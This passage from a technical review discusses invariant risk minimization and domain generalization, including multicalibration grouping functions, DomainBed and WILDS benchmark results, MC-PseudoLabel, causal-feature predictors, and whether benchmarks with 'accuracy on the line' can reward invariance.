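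### Grouping functions without recorded environments

When nobody recorded the environments, Wu and colleagues build a grouping function from hard cases. They train a reference model f₀ and assume that a case's chance of belonging to a hidden minority is proportional to its squared error, which gives

h(x, y) = a · (f₀(x) − y)² + b

for any constants a and b. The idea comes from methods that look for neglected subpopulations among the cases a model gets wrong. As Lin and colleagues' impossibility result requires, an assumption has taken the place of the missing labels, here the assumption that large errors mark a minority.

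Large errors can also come from ordinary noise. If the reference model is itself the predictor under audit, the audit at prediction level v reduces to

E[ (Y − v)³ | f₀ = v ]

For a calibrated model, this is the third central moment of the outcome, which measures skewness. A model with symmetric errors passes the audit even if there is a hidden minority, and a model of a skewed outcome such as income can fail when there is none. With outcomes of 0 or 1 and a correct predicted probability of 0.1, the moment is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072. The variant may still help when a minority produces most of the large errors, but failing the audit isn't evidence that a hidden minority exists.

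An appendix considers a more cautious class, which contains every h(x, y) between 0 and 1/s. It therefore covers every subgroup that makes up at least a share s of the source. These subgroups include the cases with the highest outcomes, and no predictor of a noisy outcome can be right on average both for those cases and for everyone else. Wu and colleagues therefore note that an exact solution may not exist and that an approximate one may be necessary.

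### Later work on multicalibration and changing labels

Most of the more recent theory uses grouping functions that do not depend on the outcome. The general framework of Ye and Li allows h to depend on x and on the prediction f(x), but f(x) is itself a function of x, so the pooled regression still passes every audit.

In the bound of Stavropoulos, any change in the relation between inputs and labels enters through λ, the combined error of the best single classifier. Earlier work had shown that such a term is unavoidable in the worst case. Reweighting the training data to look more like the target doesn't remove the problem, because it can increase λ by any amount without the learner detecting it. The bound of Wu and colleagues has no such term because it guarantees less. It compares f with post-processed versions of f, whereas Stavropoulos bounds the target error itself.

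A different way to let the labels change appears in Hu, Jayant and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Complexity of Universal Features*. They fix the distribution of X and a representation Z with finitely many values, and allow any relation at all between X and a label of 0 or 1. For each such labelling they take the best predictor from Z, which is E[Y | Z], and ask how badly it can fail multicalibration for a group of inputs f, where f(x) is 1 for members and 0 for others. Their error measure is the size of the group's bias at each prediction, weighted by the share of cases involved. Its largest value over all labellings is exactly

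E[ Var( f(X) | Z ) ]

The error is largest when the label is group membership itself, so the predictor is multicalibrated under every labelling exactly when Z nearly determines who belongs to each group. This largest error equals, up to a factor of two, the error rate of guessing membership from Z.

In the two-bit problem, let Z be X₁ and let the group be the cases with X₂ = 1. In the pool the bits agree 67.5% of the time, so the variance of group membership given Z is 0.675 × 0.325 = 0.22, and under some labelling the predictor has a bias of that size. Keeping both bits would reduce the bias to zero. Hu and colleagues fit a new predictor for every labelling, using labels from the new population, so their representation should keep whatever a future task might need. It can still be short, since the number of bits it needs grows in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the error allowed in guessing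 membership, and to the largest number of groups whose memberships can occur in every combination. Invariance, by contrast, requires discarding the background, because an invariant predictor gets no labels from the new population and can't relearn what the background means there.

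## Results on real data

In the examples so far, the change in P(Y | X) was chosen in advance. Invariance methods are useful in practice only if P(Y | X) also changes in real data and the training environments reveal enough of that change.

### How often P(Y | X) changes

In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues measured natural shifts in eight tabular datasets, which record variables such as age and income. Changes in P(Y | X) were the most common, although most machine learning research on distribution shift concerns changes in P(X). In at least 80% of 169 pairs of source and target populations, a change in P(Y | X) accounted for more than half of a predictor's loss of accuracy.

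To divide up the loss, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). We can compare P(Y | X) only at inputs that occur in both populations, so the method defines a shared distribution of inputs, proportional to s(x) · t(x) / (s(x) + t(x)), where s(x) and t(x) are the shares of source and target cases with inputs x. Write L_s(x) and L_t(x) for the predictor's average loss at x in the source and in the target. The total increase in loss is then the sum of three parts:

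E_shared[L_s] − E_source[L_s] (change in P(X))

E_shared[L_t − L_s] (change in P(Y | X))

E_target[L_t] − E_shared[L_t] (change in P(X))

In one version of the hospital example, the return rate for older patients is 30% at hospital A and 50% at hospital B. The predictor learned at A outputs 0.10 for younger patients and 0.30 for older ones.

| Age group | Share at A | Share at B | Shared distribution | Squared error at A | Squared error at B |
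|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 40% | 64% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Older | 20% | 60% | 36% | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The average squared error rises from 0.114 at A to 0.210 at B. The method splits this increase into three parts, 0.019, 0.029 and 0.048, and attributes the second, 30% of the total, to the change in P(Y | X). But if older patients at B returned at the same rate as at A, the error at B would be 0.162, which would remove half of the increase. The method gives a lower figure because its third part uses the losses at B, which already include the effect of the new return rate. Such percentages are therefore rough, although Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions depended little on which shared distribution they chose.

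The calculation needs labelled target cases, so it can explain a failure but not predict one. In one of their examples, a model that predicts employment was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. If most of such a drop comes from a change in P(Y | X), they suggest collecting labels in Maryland or looking for extra inputs that make P(Y | X) similar in both states.

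Images may shift differently from tables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that changes in P(X) dominate in computer vision because people label different images consistently, while changes in P(Y | X) dominate in tables because of missing variables and hidden confounders. The dialogue in the IRM paper makes the same argument about annotators. The image collections on which researchers have mostly tested IRM may therefore contain little of the problem that IRM is meant to solve.

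### DomainBed

The best-known comparison on images is DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, co-authors of the IRM paper, released in 2020 and extended in 2021. Two of its seven datasets consist of MNIST digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita contains the camera-trap images of Beery and colleagues. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the environments are mostly styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches.

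The 2021 version compares 14 methods. For each dataset, it hides each environment in turn, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the hidden one. Each method gets 20 random settings, and the researchers ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total. On all datasets except the two with digits, every method starts from the same pretrained network (a ResNet-50) and uses the same random cropping and recolouring.

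They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings:

- Training validation picks the setting with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.
- Leave-one-out validation trains without one of the training environments, tests on it, repeats this for each of them and picks the setting with the best average.
- Target validation picks the setting with the best accuracy on data from the hidden environment. A developer could not do this in practice.

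The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets, in per cent. CORAL matches the means and covariances of features across environments.

| Method | Training validation | Leave-one-out validation | Target validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beats carefully tuned ERM by more than one point. CORAL is an exception in their table, beating ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-out validation, but they found that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant.

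Under training validation, IRM's average is lower than ERM's almost entirely because of DomainNet, where IRM reached 33.9% and ERM 40.9%. On the other six datasets, their averages differ by only a quarter of a percentage point.

Differences of a point or two are also hard to reproduce. Under target validation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported IRM slightly ahead of ERM in the 2020 version (69.2% against 68.9%) but 1.8 points behind in 2021. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) reran ERM on Terra Incognita and got 48.6%, against a published 53.0%. That gap is larger than the one between ERM's published score and IRM's, which was 50.5%. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by almost four points, so the choice of network also mattered more than the choice of method.

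DomainBed averages results over hidden environments, while IRM aims for low risk in the worst one. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) warns that comparing methods by average performance alone can be misleading. It adds that DomainBed's image datasets have only four or six environments each, too few to compare how methods perform in unusually bad ones.

### Choosing settings without target data

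The usual ways of choosing the penalty strength λ can make the penalty ineffective. In the two-clue problem, the background is the more accurate clue in training, so validation on data from the training environments favours a λ so small that the predictor keeps using the background. Leave-one-environment-out validation has the same problem, because the background is still right 80% or 90% of the time in whichever environment is left out. With only two training environments, it also leaves just one for training, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

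On Colored MNIST in DomainBed, IRM beat ERM by about 10 points under target validation (67.7% against 57.8%) but by only half a point under training validation (52.0% against 51.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that most of the methods have settings that make them behave like ERM, such as a penalty strength of zero. A method that ties with ERM under training validation may therefore be able to do better with different settings.

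Each rule also relies on an assumption about the target. Training validation assumes that the target resembles the training data, and leave-one-out validation assumes that all environments are random draws from one pool. Under either assumption, ERM is hard to beat on average accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete without its own rule for choosing settings.

However, a better rule would not have raised IRM to ERM's level on the other datasets. With Colored MNIST excluded, IRM averaged 66.7% under target validation, compared with 70.5% for ERM.

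### Newer comparisons and large pretrained models

The 2025 revision of Wang, Liu and colleagues' study covers 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 combinations of method and settings. The robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Details such as the type of model and its settings affected performance more than how the methods defined the range of shifts to guard against. P(Y | X) does change in these data, but the study does not test IRM, because its robust methods use distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst loss over distributions close to the training data.

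Wang and colleagues' 2026 method combines an invariance penalty with extra weight on difficult cases. They report improvements over the methods it builds on, using data on house prices, land cover, faces and census records, as well as PACS. The main results are averages of three runs. The researchers constructed the groups in the face and census data themselves, so those results do not show how often such shifts arise naturally.

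Large pretrained models make the older benchmarks harder to interpret. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that web-scale training sets are so varied that they may include the test domains. If a model has already seen millions of sketches, its accuracy on the sketches in PACS is weak evidence of how it handles a new environment. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. None of these works compares IRM with ordinary fine-tuning of a current large model on a population that the model has certainly not seen, so they don't show whether invariance penalties still help at that scale.

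### Calibration methods on WILDS

WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that occurred in real use. Wald and colleagues applied their calibration methods to four of them:

- FMoW: classify land use from satellite images, scored by accuracy in the worst region.
- Camelyon17: detect tumour tissue in microscope images from a new hospital.
- CivilComments: detect toxic online comments, scored by accuracy across demographic groups.
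- PovertyMap: estimate wealth from satellite images of new countries, scored by the correlation between prediction and outcome.

The table shows the results of applying each method to a model trained by ERM. Pooled and robust recalibration are the two kinds of isotonic regression described earlier. CLOvE here fine-tunes only the top layers of the network. The numbers are averages of four runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

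| Dataset | ERM | Pooled recalibration | Robust recalibration | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW (%) | 32.6 (1.6) | 33.1 (2.1) | 37.2 (3.5) | 44.2 (1.8) |
| Camelyon17 (%) | 66.7 (14.4) | 71.2 (8.9) | 71.2 (8.6) | 75.8 (4.9) |
| CivilComments (%) | 63.7 (2.6) | 77.0 (0.5) | 79.0 (0.8) | 80.4 (0.7) |
| PovertyMap (correlation) | 0.832 (0.011) | 0.827 (0.014) | 0.834 (0.006) | not applicable |

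The 11.5-point gain on FMoW is far larger than the variation between runs. It is also the best evidence that comparing environments helps, because pooled recalibration hardly changed the score. However, the comparison doesn't include a network with the same fine-tuning but no calibration penalty, so extra training could explain part of the gain.

On CivilComments the improvement is just as clear, but 13 of the 17 points came from pooled recalibration, which ignores differences between environments. For a yes-or-no label, recalibration changes accuracy only by moving the decision threshold, so most of this gain probably came from correcting a badly placed threshold rather than from reducing reliance on a spurious correlation.

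On Camelyon17, ERM's accuracy varied so much between runs that a 9-point gain is only about 1.2 times its standard error. CLOvE improved a CORAL model there by 7.5 points, or about 2.6 standard errors. The PovertyMap differences are well within the noise.

IRM did not do well in these tests. Before recalibration, it reached 31.3% on FMoW and 40.6% on CivilComments, both below ERM, and its 4-point lead on Camelyon17 was within the noise. After fine-tuning with CLOvE, the IRM model reached 42.2% on FMoW, still below the 44.2% that the ERM model reached with the same fine-tuning.

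Wald and colleagues changed the validation data where they could, so that it came from several environments. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with other published results on WILDS.

### MC-PseudoLabel on three datasets

Wu and colleagues tested MC-PseudoLabel on three regression tasks. ACSIncome uses US census data to predict income, and its environments are occupations with similar average incomes. PovertyMap is the WILDS dataset, with urban and rural areas as environments. Its score is the worse of the urban and rural correlations, which is why it is much lower than the overall correlation that Wald and colleagues report. In VesselPower, the task is to predict a merchant ship's power consumption at different times and wind speeds. The dataset has no recorded environments, so Wu and colleagues used the algorithm's variant for hard cases.

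The experiments followed DomainBed's procedure, with 20 random settings per method. The table gives results under training validation, except in the last row, which shows a model trained on data from the target. Lower errors and higher correlations are better. The ± figures are standard errors over three runs, or over five data splits for PovertyMap.

| Method | ACSIncome (error) | PovertyMap (correlation) | VesselPower (error) |
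|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.487 ± 0.009 | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 1.92 ± 0.23 |
| IRM | 0.466 ± 0.002 | 0.38 ± 0.07 | not tested |
| CLOvE | 0.455 ± 0.005 | 0.46 ± 0.09 | not tested |
| MC-PseudoLabel | 0.428 ± 0.009 | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 1.61 ± 0.20 |
| ERM trained on target data | 0.332 ± 0.001 | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 1.18 ± 0.01 |

Only the ACSIncome results show a clear difference. MC-PseudoLabel's lead over ERM there is 0.059, more than four times its standard error. Its lead over CLOvE, the best of the other methods, is about 2.6 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three runs.

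On PovertyMap, a lead of 0.02 with errors near 0.07 is too small to show a real difference, and the gap of 0.10 between ERM and IRM is only about one standard error. If every method used the same five splits, comparing them split by split would give a sharper test, but the paper reports only averages. On VesselPower, MC-PseudoLabel's lead over ERM is also about one standard error, and it is not clearly better than the two reweighting methods that reached 1.69.

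The models trained on target data show how much room for improvement remains. On ACSIncome, MC-PseudoLabel closed 38% of the gap between ERM and such a model. It closed 42% on VesselPower and 9% on PovertyMap, but these two figures are very uncertain.

Part of the advantage over ERM comes from the choice of settings. When Wu and colleagues chose settings with target data, ERM's error on ACSIncome fell to 0.452, lower than IRM's 0.465 and about the same as CLOvE's 0.450. IRM and CLOvE therefore did better than ERM under training validation mostly because poorly chosen settings hurt them less. MC-PseudoLabel still had the lowest error, 0.411. It has no penalty strength to choose, so its 20 random settings also had to cover fewer parameters.

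On VesselPower, the versions of MC-PseudoLabel with lower error in training also tended to have lower error in the target. This was not true of ERM. If the pattern holds beyond the one dataset and one network architecture tested so far, a developer could choose settings for MC-PseudoLabel from training data alone. That would be a practical advantage even where its best score is no better than those of other methods.

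No independent group appears to have replicated the MC-PseudoLabel scores. Wu and colleagues came closest to replicating the CLOvE results. They found an improvement over ERM on ACSIncome but not on PovertyMap, and they didn't test on FMoW, where Wald and colleagues found the clearest gain.

### Predicting from causes alone

The theory behind IRM suggests that a predictor based on the causes of the outcome should transfer best. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 tabular tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the inputs that causally influence the outcome, trained some models on those inputs alone and others on all inputs, and tested both groups of models in other domains.

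Nastl and Hardt found that models using all inputs were more accurate in every task than models restricted to causal inputs, and that the drop in accuracy between domains was no smaller for the causal models. Machine learning methods that use causal ideas to generalise across domains did no better than standard models trained on the causal inputs. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data either failed to run or chose inputs that worked no better. The results held when the researchers allowed for mistakes in their classification of the inputs.

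*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the causal inputs had an unstable relation to the outcome, while some non-causal inputs had a stable one. On this reading, the tests show that the causal theory's assumptions did not hold in these datasets, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the assumptions do hold. This is a fair defence of the theory, which does not apply when its assumptions fail. But Nastl and Hardt were testing advice that a developer could follow, and the reply concedes that choosing inputs because they are causes is not enough. A developer would have to check whether each input's relation to the outcome is stable across environments, which is closer to what IRM does than to selecting causes by hand.

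### Can these benchmarks reward invariance?

On many benchmarks, the models that are most accurate on the source data are also the most accurate on the target data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that such benchmarks cannot test whether a method avoids spurious correlations, because their target data don't contain shifts that make those correlations harmful.

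In the two-clue problem, a benchmark can rank ERM above the invariant predictor even though ERM relies on the background, an unstable clue. If the background is right 85% of the time in training and 78% in the target, it is still more accurate in the target than shape, which is right 75% of the time. The invariant predictor wins only if the background is right less than 75% of the time in the target.

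DomainBed's results fit this argument. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observed in the 2020 version of their paper that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment affects the true relation between image and label. It is also the only one on which IRM had a large advantage over ERM, and IRM had that advantage only with target validation. The ACSIncome results also fit the argument, since the environments there probably differ in P(Y | X), and every invariance method in the table beat ERM under training validation.

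Terra Incognita fits less well. Its backgrounds differ between cameras, and error rates roughly double at new locations, so it should be a good test of whether a method avoids relying on backgrounds. Yet IRM scored 1.5 points above ERM with training validation and 2.5 points below it with target validation. Either the backgrounds were not misleading enough at the hidden locations, or the IRM predictor still relied on them, but we can't tell which from the accuracy scores alone.

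This ambiguity weakens the argument of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* If a win for ERM always counts as a sign that the benchmark is unsuitable, no result could count against invariance methods. To avoid this, researchers need to show that a shift is harmful without using the invariance methods' scores, for instance by checking whether models with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy.

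Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a related check in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They search the target data of widely used benchmarks for subsets of similar cases in which accuracy on the line does not hold, and find such subsets even where it holds for the target as a whole. An average over all target cases can therefore hide a group for which a spurious correlation is harmful. Because the search looks for such subsets, it could also pick up chance patterns, so it matters that the cases in them have something recognisable in common.

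Their result doesn't show that IRM would do better on those subsets, and the ordinary average still matters to someone who will use the predictor on the whole target population. The tabular shifts of Wang, Liu and colleagues would be a stronger test of invariance methods, because P(Y | X) often changes there and accuracy on the line often fails, but their published comparison does not include such methods. Nastl and Hardt tested causal methods on tabular data and found no benefit. However, their models with all inputs were the most accurate in both the source and the target, and Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues would expect no benefit in that situation.
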